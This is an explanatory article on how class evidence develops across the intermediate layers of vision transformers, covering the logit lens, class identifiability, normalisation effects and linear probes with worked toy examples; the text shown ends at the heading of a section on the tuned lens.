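# How class evidence develops across the intermediate layers of vision transformers

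## How a vision transformer arrives at a class score

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector of numbers, and passes those vectors through a stack of processing blocks before scoring the image against a list of classes such as dog, wolf and cat. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the design, with as few changes as possible, from the transformers that already dominated language processing. Normally the network computes class scores only once, after the last block. To study how it arrives at them, researchers also compute scores from the vectors at earlier blocks and plot them block by block. These curves depend on both the vectors and the rule chosen for turning them into scores, so a pattern that can look like a decision taking shape, with one class ahead until another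 overtakes it, can come from either.

### Patches, tokens and blocks

A model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels splits a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix maps each patch's numbers to a vector of width D, called an image token. D is the same in every block. In the Base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, D is 768 and there are 12 blocks. The Large model has 24 blocks of width 1,024, and the Huge model has 32 blocks of width 1,280.

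Image tokens contain no information about where their patches were in the image, so the model adds a learned position vector to each one. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a Base model on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with five labelled examples per class, leaving out the position vectors lowered accuracy from about 64 to 61 per cent. The model also adds an extra vector, called the class token (CLS), to the start of the sequence. Its starting value is learned and is the same for every image.

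Each block then updates all the tokens in two steps. Writing $z_l$ for the tokens after block $l$ and LN for layer normalisation,

$$z'_l = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{l-1})) + z_{l-1}, \qquad z_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_l)) + z'_l .$$

The attention layer moves information between tokens. For every token it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, each through its own learned matrix. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of their width, measures how well the two match. A softmax converts these matches into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and the token receives the weighted sum of all the values. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* that more weight on one patch means less on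 the rest, because the weights sum to one. Each block of the Base model runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel, then joins their outputs and maps the result back to width 768.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each token separately. In the Base model, it expands the token's vector from 768 to 3,072 entries, applies a smooth nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. Only attention carries information between tokens. Because the class token starts out the same for every image, all its information about a particular image must come through attention.

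Layer normalisation also works token by token. It shifts and rescales the entries of a vector to have mean zero and variance one, then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned amounts. In the equations above, it acts on the input of each layer and does not change the running vector.

After the last block the model normalises the class token once more and multiplies it by the final classifier, a matrix with one row of D numbers per class. The dot product of row $w_c$ with the normalised state $y$ is the logit of class $c$, and a softmax turns the logits $s_c$ into probabilities:

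$$s_c = w_c \cdot y, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a classifier with a hidden layer during pre-training and replaced it with this single matrix when they fine-tuned the model on its target classes. The replacement makes the network easier to study because each class then has exactly one row. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig call these rows class prototypes in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023).

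Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the ratio of two classes' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits. This difference is called the margin of one class over the other.

### Class token or average

Some vision transformers classify an image from a class token, while others average the image tokens after the last block and apply the classifier to the average. According to *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025), CeiT and T2T-ViT use a class token, while Swin Transformer and CPVT average. The choice makes little difference to accuracy. Averaging performed very poorly when Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried it, but they traced the whole gap to an unsuitable learning rate. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov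 and colleagues compared a class token, averaging, and a small attention layer that pools the image tokens, and found that all three did about equally well. They dropped the class token to save memory, because adding it to the 256 patches made 257 tokens, which their chips padded to 384, the next multiple of 128.

For anyone reading scores inside the network the choice matters a good deal more. Averaging and multiplying by a matrix are both linear, so in an averaging model

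$$w_c \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot x_i ,$$

provided that any normalisation comes before the averaging. The logit of "dog" is then the mean of the dog scores of the separate image tokens, and one can lay those scores over the image as a heat map, which is what *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) does. In a class-token model the image tokens count only through what attention carries from them to the class token. After the attention layer of the last block there is no further transfer, and whatever the last block adds to the image tokens has no effect on the answer.

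Some current classifiers fit neither description. The one in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) takes the class token joined end to end with the average of the image tokens, so each class row has 2 × D entries. The classifier that Dallain and colleagues load for DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, takes the class tokens from the last four blocks together. There is no single way to apply such a classifier to the state after block 5, because a researcher must first decide how to split the classifier's rows.

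### Why a classifier fits at any depth

The plus signs in the block equations are what make intermediate scores possible. No layer replaces a token's vector. Each adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who studied language models, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself: layers take their input from it and add their output back, and what a layer has added persists unless a later layer removes it. For the class token, with $a_l$ and $m_l$ for what the attention and MLP layers of block $l$ add,

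$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l) .$$

Every partial sum and every class row has D entries, so the multiplication works after block 3 just as it does after block 12. If we set normalisation aside, the resulting score is exactly the logit that the model would give if every later layer added nothing.

In a working model, the later layers always add something, and ordinary training computes its error only from the final output. In a class-token classifier, as Vilas and colleagues note, the class token after the last block is the only vector multiplied by the class matrix during training. Training adjusts the earlier blocks only through their effect on that vector. An early block can therefore store evidence for "dog" in a direction that the final classifier does not use, without raising the training error, as long as a later block converts it. It can likewise leave a high "wolf" score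 in the stream if a later block reliably cancels it.

A class row fitted to class tokens during training may also not suit image tokens of the same width, because the two kinds of token may keep their information in different places. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured how similar the class token and the image tokens are before and after the normalisation that precedes attention. The normalisation pushed the similarity to around zero or below in every pre-trained model they examined, including one trained with labels. In a model trained without labels, they also found that the two kinds of token shared fewer of their largest-valued entries in deeper layers.

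A few designs do require intermediate states to align with the class rows. One of the seven variants that Vilas and colleagues tested has an added module that does this for all tokens. For the rest, researchers have to test each model to find out whether its intermediate scores mean anything.

### A worked example: dog, wolf and cat

Suppose that states have only two entries and that the final classifier has three rows: dog (1, 0), wolf (0.8, 0.6) and cat (0, 1). A photograph of a dog goes in, and after three successive blocks the class token is (0.5, 0.6), then (1.2, 0.8), then (3, 0.5). The example leaves out normalisation for simplicity. (With two entries it would flatten almost every state to (1, −1) or (−1, 1) before the learned rescaling, and there would be little left to look at.)

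The wolf logit after the first block is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. The others follow in the same way.

| State after | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Dog minus wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1: (0.5, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Block 2: (1.2, 0.8) | 1.20 | 1.44 | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Block 3: (3, 0.5) | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

Wolf has the highest score after blocks 1 and 2. Dog is last after block 1 and takes the lead only at the end. The exponentials of the final scores are about 20.1 for dog, 14.9 for wolf and 1.65 for cat, which gives probabilities of about 0.55, 0.41 and 0.045.

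Wolf's logit rises at every step, and dog's overtakes it by rising faster. The change in ranking therefore doesn't have to mean that the network first identified the animal as a wolf and then rejected that answer. Block 2 adds (0.7, 0.2) to the state, which raises dog's logit by 0.70 and wolf's by 0.68, so the margin barely moves. Block 3 adds (1.8, −0.3), which raises dog's logit by 1.80 and wolf's by 1.26, putting dog ahead.

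The position of the rows also affects the scores. Wolf's row lies between those of dog and cat, so a state that is undecided between dog and cat scores highest on wolf. For instance, the state (1, 1) gives dog 1, cat 1 and wolf 1.4. An early lead for wolf could therefore come from wolf-like features that the network found in the picture, or equally from an undecided state and the position of wolf's row.

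### What "class evidence at layer l" can mean

A paper that reports class evidence at some layer may be making a fairly weak claim or a strong one, and each needs different observations to support it.

The weakest claim is that the class is decodable, meaning that some readout, possibly one built for the purpose, can recover it from the state. To test this, a researcher trains a linear probe, a new classifier fitted to the states of that layer while the model stays fixed, and checks whether it predicts the class of unseen images more often than chance. Suppose the toy states had a third entry that every class row multiplied by zero, and that after block 1 this entry were +2 for dogs and −2 for wolves. A probe would separate dogs from wolves perfectly, but the final classifier's logits would not change. The probe also would not show whether later blocks use the third entry, and *Understanding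 AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

A more specific claim is that the final classifier can already identify the class from an intermediate state. The logit lens tests this by applying the model's own class rows to that state. The test checks whether the correct class ranks at or near the top over many images, and does so more often than in a comparison network with random weights. Success implies that the class is decodable, since the final classifier is one possible readout, but a class can be decodable long before the final classifier can identify it.

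*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this test to the class token and treats the class with the highest logit as the model's prediction at that layer. Calling it a prediction overstates the result. Two works on language models interpret the test more cautiously. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) takes the result as a measure of how close a state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, and leaves open what the state would become after further processing. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite an answer that ranks first halfway through the model.

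The strongest claim is that the model uses the evidence, which reading the states cannot establish. Testing it requires changing the state at that layer, running the remaining blocks and checking whether the output changes. One way to do this is activation patching, which replaces the state with the corresponding one from another image. The dog-wolf-cat table cannot be used to test this claim for its toy network because it lists only states and has no blocks to rerun.

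Vilas and colleagues found that in the last block of ViT-B/32, a class-token model with 32-pixel patches, the final classifier ranked the correct class first for about 61 per cent of image tokens. Those tokens cannot affect the answer, however, because nothing carries information out of them after that block.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on a blank grid and found mismatches between how well probes could recover the count from a token and whether that token affected the model's answer. By the middle blocks, probes recovered the count from the class token with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that token with one from an image with a different count flipped the answer only in the final blocks. Replacing image tokens that covered a shape could flip the answer in the middle blocks, where probes recovered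 the count from them poorly, but had no effect in the final blocks, where probes did well.

These results come from one model trained on an artificial task, so the depths at which things happen probably don't carry over to photographs. They still show that accurate probing doesn't establish that the model uses the information. The model may also have used the class token's content in the middle blocks, even though the replacement failed there. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still writing to the class token at that depth. If so, the untouched image tokens could have supplied the original count again.

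## Reading intermediate layers with the model's own classifier

The logit lens is the cheapest way to get class scores from the middle of a vision transformer, because it reuses the classifier that the model already has. A researcher runs an image through the network as usual and saves the class token after every block. Each saved vector then goes through the two steps that normally follow the last block, which are the final layer normalisation (written $\mathrm{LN}_f$ below) and the multiplication by the class matrix. For the class token $x_l$ after block $l$, the logit of class $c$ is

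$$s_c^{(l)} = w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}_f(x_l).$$

Sorting the logits ranks the classes at that layer. The same calculation works for an image token.

Some papers, including one by Vilas and colleagues, print a shorter formula, $w_c \cdot x_l$, without the normalisation. In their case this may only be shorthand, because they also omit it from their formula for the model's real output, where a standard vision transformer applies it. The two formulas can rank the classes differently. In the second state of the worked example, (1.2, 0.8), wolf scored highest. If the learned part of the normalisation halves the first entry and doubles the second, the state becomes (0.6, 1.6), and cat scores highest with 1.60, against 1.44 for wolf and 0.60 for dog. Researchers can easily check their code at the last block, where only the full formula reproduces the model's actual answer.

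### Where the method comes from

The name dates from the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, in which nostalgebraist applied the output matrix of GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next piece of text, to the states between its 48 layers. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave guesses of roughly the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and the layers after those refined them. By the middle of the network, the model's eventual first choice usually already ranked high among the 50,257 candidates.

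Those ranks are for the class the model finally chooses, whether or not it is correct, so every curve must end in first place. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) also uses the model's final ranking as its reference when it applies the lens to the class token of a ViT-L/16. It can therefore use 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, whose ten labels do not match the classifier's 1,000 classes. Vilas and colleagues track the correct class instead, so their curves can end below the maximum when the model is wrong.

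nostalgebraist also wondered why the trick works at all. One can imagine a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the output matrix would then produce nonsense until the very end. The post offers two reasons why trained networks do not do this. Each layer adds to a running vector, so the coordinates stay the same unless something gives the network a reason to change them. And weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over one big one. Both reasons carry over to vision transformers trained in the usual way. GPT-2 has a further advantage, though: it uses one matrix both to turn words into vectors and to turn vectors back into words. A vision transformer has separate matrices for patches and classes, as Vilas and colleagues point out, so its earliest states have no built-in connection to the class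 rows.

Vision researchers tried something similar before the lens was named. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) studied ResNets, convolutional image classifiers whose blocks also add to a running state. They applied the network's classifier after each block in the last stage, where the states have the right shape for it, and found that accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. They also followed borderline images, for which a probability change of less than 10 per cent would flip the answer to or from the correct class. The next block corrected a good share of these.

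Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, did the same with a vision transformer two years before Vilas and colleagues. They took three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and passed the class token from every block through the final normalisation and classifier without further training. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost zero for blocks 1 to 6 and rose to considerable levels towards the last block. They were studying adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. By attacking the classifiers at all blocks together, they produced images that also fooled other models more often.

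Vilas and colleagues cite that work and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown that such a projection could reverse-engineer vision transformers. This is fair if the emphasis is on reverse-engineering, because Naseer and colleagues used the intermediate scores to build an attack. Naseer and colleagues also scored only class tokens. In their 2023 study, Vilas and colleagues applied the classifier to image tokens as well and examined how their class scores develop. They do not use the name "logit lens", but the Frankfurt group's web page *mechanistic interpretability* now describes the work as an extension of the logit lens.

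### Class identifiability in seven vision transformers

Vilas and colleagues measured how high the correct class ranks when a token goes through the final classifier. If $k$ is the position of the correct class in the sorted list, counting from 0, and $|C|$ is the number of classes, the class identifiability of the token is

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}.$$

A score of 1 means that the correct class comes first. The lowest possible score is $1/|C|$, or 0.001 with 1,000 classes.

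The study used five randomly chosen validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlines of the labelled objects. Six of the seven models classify from a class token. Of these, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have 12 blocks and differ in patch size, while ViT-L/16 has 24 blocks. A fourth model was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and a fifth, labelled MIIL, was pretrained on a version of ImageNet-21k with better labels. The sixth has the added alignment module, which Naseer and colleagues designed and call token refinement. The seventh model classifies from the average of its image tokens.

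Mean identifiability rose over the blocks in all seven models, for both class tokens and image tokens, though image tokens varied more. For the last block, the study also counted how many image tokens ranked the correct class first and how many images had at least one such token.

| Model | Image tokens ranking the correct class first (%) | Images with at least one such token (%) | Model accuracy (%) |
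|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73 | 95.58 | 81.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04 | 97.45 | 85.69 |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58 | 97.12 | 86.00 |
| MIIL | 78.52 | 95.52 | 86.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.35 | not given | not given |
| Refinement | 79.64 | 96.26 | 84.97 |
| Averaging | 52.09 | 98.53 | 84.13 |

Two figures in the first column are not comparable with the rest. The CIFAR-100 model ranks only 100 classes, so its chance rate is 1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for 1,000 classes. The refinement model had extra training to produce this kind of agreement. The other figures range from 52 to 79 per cent, several hundred times the chance rate for 1,000 classes.

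The averaging model scores lowest on this measure, even though its image tokens are the only ones in the table that feed directly into the answer. Its accuracy is still 84 per cent, because an average can favour the right class even when many single tokens do not. Their mistakes point to different classes and partly cancel. The last-block image tokens in class-token models score better, although nothing in those models requires them to score well.

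In every model with reported figures, the share of images with at least one token that ranked the correct class first was higher than the model's accuracy. Vilas and colleagues conclude that some tokens in misclassified images still contain information about the correct class. That is plausible, but images can also pass this test by chance. If 196 tokens each ranked 1,000 classes independently and at random, about 18 per cent of images would have at least one token that ranked the correct class first. Photographs also often show several objects. Joseph (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, applied the final classifier to every patch of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. In the last layer, the patches on the cat were classified as cat and those on the toilet as toilet. If the official label were "toilet" and the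 model answered "cat", the image would count as misclassified with the correct class present in some tokens, even though the patches on both objects were classified correctly.

### Object and background

Vilas and colleagues used the object outlines in ImageNet-S to separate image tokens that cover the labelled object from context tokens, which cover its surroundings. The correct class ranked high earlier and more strongly for object tokens than for context tokens. In the last block of ViT-B/32, it ranked first for 71.91 per cent of object tokens and 56.24 per cent of context tokens.

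So more than half of the background ends up labelled as the object. This is slightly at odds with Joseph's photograph, where the patches divided neatly between the cat and the toilet. One possible reason is that ImageNet's 1,000 classes include toilets but may not include much of what appears in backgrounds, such as plain grass or sky. A single clear photograph is also weak evidence about the average over thousands.

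Vilas and colleagues suggest two ways a background token could score high on the object's class. Attention may copy information from the object's tokens into it, or training may have made the class row respond to the object's typical surroundings, so that water raises the score for "boat" even where there is no boat. The lens cannot distinguish these explanations because both can produce the same score. When the researchers removed object tokens or context tokens from the input, they found some support for both.

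### How the choice of measure changes the curve

Identifiability can be high even when the correct class ranks well below first. With 1,000 classes, a correct class at position 50 scores 0.95, and moving it to first place adds only 0.05. A random ranking averages about 0.5, so a curve that starts there has completed nine tenths of its possible rise when the correct class reaches position 50.

If 100 of the 1,000 classes were breeds of dog, and an intermediate state indicated only that the picture shows a dog, the 100 breeds would fill the top 100 positions in an arbitrary order. The correct breed would be at position 49.5 on average, counting from 0, which gives an identifiability of 0.95. Accuracy would be 1 per cent. The identifiability curve would therefore be close to its maximum before the network had distinguished between the breeds.

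*Lab Note*, a personal research log from January 2026, shows something close to this in a real model. It plots both measures for the class token of a ViT-B/16 with 1,000 classes. At layer 5, identifiability was about 95 per cent and accuracy about 10 per cent. According to the log, this means that the correct class is frequently in the top 5 per cent. An average of 0.95 fits that, but it does not determine how the ranks are distributed. For example, most images may have the correct class in the top ten while a few have it near the bottom. The median rank, or the share of images with the correct class in the top five, would help show the distribution.

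The difference between the measures also explains much of an apparent disagreement about when class evidence appears. Naseer and colleagues found almost no class evidence in the first half of DeiT, while Vilas and colleagues found that it rises from the early blocks onwards. The two studies used different models as well as different measures, but *Lab Note* shows that the measures alone can produce a gap this large on one model at one layer. Accuracy does not reflect a rise in the correct class's rank unless that class reaches first place. Accuracy and margins are therefore better suited to determining when a network has settled on an answer, while identifiability is better suited to detecting whether any class information is present.

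*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* uses another measure, the first layer at which the correct class ranks highest. The average includes only images for which this happens at some layer, so the averages for two models cover different sets of images. If a model starts to get some hard images right, but only in its last block, its average will be later even if nothing changes for the other images.

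### Comparison with an untrained network

Vilas and colleagues used a more demanding baseline than random ranking. They compared each model with a copy that had random weights and marked the blocks where the trained model scored significantly higher. The untrained copy has the same patches, attention layers and running sums, so if its scores also rose across the blocks, the rise would come from the architecture or the formula rather than from learned classes.

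With thousands of images and many tokens in each, however, even a small advantage can be statistically significant. A block that averages 0.55 against 0.50 may pass the test even though the correct class still ranks 450th on average. The comparison shows where class information first becomes detectable, and the height of the curve shows how much there is.

The untrained copy also has random class rows, so it differs from the real model in both the states and the classifier. A simple additional control would keep the trained model and score each image against another image's label. This would preserve any general preference for certain classes and remove only the connection between image and label.

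### Vector length and normalisation

The dot product of a state and a class row scales with the length of the state. Doubling the second state of the worked example, from (1.2, 0.8) to (2.4, 1.6), doubles the logits to 2.40 for dog, 2.88 for wolf and 1.60 for cat. Wolf's lead over dog grows from 0.24 to 0.48, and its softmax probability rises from about 0.43 to 0.53. The order of the classes does not change, so neither do accuracy and identifiability, but a plot of margins or probabilities would show growing confidence in wolf even though only the length of the state changed.

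States tend to lengthen with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that adding a layer's output to the running vector makes the vector longer whenever the output points partly in the same direction. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), states in language models often grow by several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) also found this growth in several language models, with extreme cases in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The mechanism applies to any network that adds layer outputs to a running vector, but the size of the effect must be measured in each vision transformer.

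A state's length can hide changes as well as exaggerate them. The three states in the worked example have lengths of about 0.78, 1.44 and 3.04. Wolf's raw lead over dog barely changes between blocks 1 and 2, from 0.26 to 0.24. If we first rescale each state to length one, the lead falls from 0.33 to 0.17. Block 2 turned the state noticeably towards dog, but it also made the state longer, which kept the raw lead almost the same.

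The final normalisation rescales every state to length $\sqrt{D}$, about 27.7 for 768 entries, before applying its learned adjustments. A state and its double therefore give the same logits. The original lens, from nostalgebraist's post, used states taken after this rescaling but before the learned adjustments, so it also removed most of the effect of length.

But the length of the state also affects the computation, and normalising hides it. Each layer works on a normalised copy of the running vector, so block 3 of a real network would add the same amount to the second state whether or not we had doubled it. In the worked example that amount is (1.8, −0.3). Dog leads by 0.30 when we add it to the original state, but by only 0.06 when we add it to the doubled state, which gives (4.2, 1.3). If we had tripled the state, wolf would have won by 5.58 to 5.40. The longer the state, the less a later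 layer's addition changes its direction. The lens with normalisation gives all three versions of the state the same scores at block 2, so it makes sense to plot the state's length next to the normalised margins.

### Classes that score well on every image

Before the first block, the class token is the same for every image, so the lens must return the same ranking each time. If wolf happens to come first in that ranking, photographs of wolves get a perfect identifiability score before the network has processed any patches.

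Averaging over classes conceals a general preference for some of them. In a test set with equally many images of each of 1,000 classes, any fixed ranking gives an accuracy of 0.1 per cent and a mean identifiability of 0.5005, because each class occupies one position. A random ranking has the same averages. A general preference therefore does not inflate the mean curves of Vilas and colleagues if the classes are equally frequent, but it can badly distort the curve of a single class. One of the beginner's exercises that Joseph suggests is to find out whether a vision transformer identifies certain classes earlier than others, and there a fixed preference could be mistaken for early recognition. It could also produce an early "first emergence" of the correct class.

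How large can such a preference be after the first block? Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured it in language models. They averaged the lens's probabilities over many pieces of text, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and compared the two averages. With $\bar p(v)$ for the average final probability of word $v$ and $\bar q_l(v)$ for its average probability under the lens at layer $l$, the bias in bits is

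$$\sum_v \bar p(v) \log_2 \frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_l(v)} .$$

The sum is zero if the lens is right on average, even if it is wrong about individual texts. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of four bits means that the lens gives words, on average, a sixteenth of the probability they receive in the model's final output. This is a geometric average, weighted by how often the model predicts each word. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M differed from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

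Belrose and colleagues point out a problem with interpreting a trajectory as an opinion that changes with new evidence. If the lens overrates wolf at block 3 on every image, we can predict before seeing an image that wolf's score will later fall, so the fall gives us no information about what the network detected in that image.

Their figures are for language models with vocabularies of tens of thousands of words, and a classifier with 1,000 classes may behave differently. The same test is easy to apply to image classifiers. On a balanced set of photographs, an accurate classifier's average final probabilities should be roughly even across the classes, so a lens that gives wolf 10 per cent on average at some layer is plainly biased there. A researcher can remove the constant part of this bias by subtracting each class's average logit at that layer. The corrected score then measures how much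 more this image looks like a wolf than the average image does. However, the corrected curve no longer ends exactly at the model's own output.

The list of classes also restricts what the lens can show. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, consider the lens technically easy to apply to vision transformers but too limited to capture the richness of visual representations. In an example from Joseph's post, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent yellow, wing, goldfinch, bird or animal, but the lens can only express these as scores for ImageNet classes. In one of Joseph's pictures, the lens classified the centre of a green apple as a bagel. The token there may well have represented something round and smooth, for which the classifier has no class.

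### What the later blocks would have added

An intermediate score is what the model would output if the remaining blocks added nothing. Joseph describes this as equivalent to deleting those blocks. Nobody trained the shortened network to classify images.

Suppose that block 3 in the worked example added (1.8, −0.3) for every image, raising dog by 0.54 relative to wolf. A state in which wolf leads by 0.24 after block 2 would then already be certain to end as dog, but the lens would still give wolf. Belrose and colleagues argue more generally that if later layers add something that is not zero on average, the network can rely on that average as a constant, and leaving it out gives the classifier a kind of vector it was not trained on. Their first correction adds a learned constant to the state at each layer. Their full method, the tuned lens, also converts the state's coordinates.

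The coordinates need converting because they can change from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared which entries of the state vary together at different layers, and found that the patterns grew less alike the further apart the layers were. In other language models the lens failed more visibly. It gave no interpretable predictions for a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, and in BLOOM and OPT 125M its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input word. A vision transformer cannot repeat its input in this way, because its inputs are patches and its outputs are classes. An extension of the lens by nostalgebraist, which keeps the last layer and removes only the layers between it and the one being read, partly helped with GPT-Neo.

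In image models, the lens probably leaves out less at later blocks, so it should be most trustworthy near the end. Jastrzębski and colleagues compared the length of each block's output with the length of the state it received. In two of their four ResNets, the first few blocks added vectors up to twice as long as the state, and later blocks added much less. ResNets are not transformers, but the DeiT results of Naseer and colleagues fit the pattern, since the lens classified well only in the later blocks.

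The first six blocks may have scored almost zero because their class tokens contain hardly any information about the class, or because that information is in a form that does not yet fit the class rows. Naseer and colleagues favour the second explanation. They froze the model and trained a small refinement module after each block for one pass through the ImageNet training images. Accuracy rose sharply, especially in the earlier blocks.

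This is good evidence that the early blocks hold much more class information than the lens recovers. It is weaker evidence about the class token, because the module also runs the image tokens from the same block through a convolutional layer and adds the result to the class token before classification. Some of the gain may therefore come from information that attention had not yet carried to the class token.

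## Reading intermediate layers with newly trained classifiers

A linear probe may find the class in an early state where the final classifier cannot, because the probe does not need that state to have the form that the last block produces. However, the accuracy curve may then partly reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the network had computed by that layer.

### How to train a probe at each layer

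Take a ViT-B/16 with 1,000 classes. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled photographs through it and saves the 768 entries of the class token after block 5. The probe for that layer consists of a matrix $V_5$ with one row per class and a vector $c_5$ with one constant per class, 769,000 numbers in all. Training adjusts them to make the true label $y$ as probable as possible:

$$\min_{V_l,\,c_l}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \mathrm{softmax}(V_l x_l + c_l)_y\right].$$

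The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on photographs that played no part in its training, and repeats the procedure for the other blocks.

Reading a twelve-block model this way requires twelve separate classifiers, and their scores are not on the same scale. If the dog score exceeds the wolf score by 2 after block 5 and by 3 after block 6, the increase may only mean that the block 6 classifier learned larger weights. Comparing accuracies is safer, but they can also mislead if the states differ in norm, because an early state with a small norm needs larger weights to produce the same logits, and most training recipes penalise large weights. Rescaling the states of every layer to the same average norm before training removes this disadvantage.

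Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In the convolutional networks they studied, classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier as depth increased. Since each layer computes its output from the previous one, the deeper layers added no information about the image but made more of the existing information available to a linear classifier. In a vision transformer, attention can also bring new information into the class token from one block to the next.

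Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained probes on vision transformers in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They found better intermediate representations in models pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, than in models trained on ImageNet alone. Two vision transformers with the same architecture can therefore have quite different probe accuracies across their layers.

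### Probe curves for five pretrained models

*Lab Note*, the research log from January 2026, trained probes on the class tokens of five models. The models differ in how they were trained and in which tokens they normally take the answer from.

| Model | Training | Tokens behind the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Labels, on ImageNet-21k | Class token |
| DeiT | ImageNet with 1,000 classes, imitating a convolutional network | Class token averaged with an extra "distillation" token |
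| BEiT | Reconstructing hidden patches, then labels | Class token |
| DINOv2 | Reconstructing hidden patches and matching crops of the same image | Class token joined to the average of the image tokens |
| CLIP | Matching images with text | Average of the image tokens |

Probe accuracy rose gradually with depth in all five models. The most surprising result is for CLIP, where a probe on the last layer's class token did better than the model's own classifier. The version tested classifies from the averaged image tokens and doesn't use the class token. CLIP's original training did use it, which probably explains why the token holds so much class information.

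These results are preliminary because they come from one researcher's informal log, which was not peer reviewed. The author describes the data only as subsets of ImageNet's training and validation images. The direction of the curves is more trustworthy than their exact height. Still, the gradual rise in DeiT fits the evidence from Naseer and colleagues that the early blocks of such models hold class information that the final classifier misses.

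### A change of encoding

*Lab Note* plots both readouts together for the ViT-B/16. Probes fitted to each layer were substantially more accurate than the final classifier applied to the same class tokens, and *Lab Note* concludes that how the token represents the label appears to change across the layers.

Suppose, for example, that after block 1 every dog gives the state (0.2, 1) and every cat gives (1, 0.2), and that block 2 swaps the two entries. The final classifier has the row (1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for cat. Applied after block 1, it labels every dog a cat and every cat a dog, so its accuracy is zero. A probe with these rows swapped labels every image correctly at the same point. Block 2 only rearranges the class information already present so that the final classifier gives the correct labels.

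The gap on the ViT-B/16 could have other causes, though. A probe has its own constants $c_l$, so unlike the logit lens, it can cancel a fixed preference for certain classes. If subtracting each class's average logit brought the lens close to the probe, the class directions might hardly have changed. Retraining may also help by itself, for instance if the probe's training images differ from the model's. Both readouts get the same finished state at the last block, so any gap that remains there measures the benefit of retraining. Only the additional gap at earlier blocks is a sign of a different encoding.

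A more direct test is to train a readout on one layer and use it on another. Belrose and colleagues did this in Pythia 12B, a language model, with the tuned lens described below. They measured the transfer penalty, the increase in loss when a lens fitted to one layer reads a different one. The penalty was small between neighbouring layers. It tended to be larger when the two layers differed more in how their entries varied together, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the penalty and the similarity of those patterns. So the encoding in that model changes gradually from layer to layer.

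From layer 5 onwards, a few entries of Pythia's states vary far more than the rest, and lenses fitted to those layers did worse on earlier layers than lenses fitted to earlier layers did on those. A similar 12-by-12 grid for a ViT-B/16 would show whether its class encoding drifts in this way or switches at a particular block. Making the grid would take little extra work once the twelve probes are trained.

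### The tuned lens

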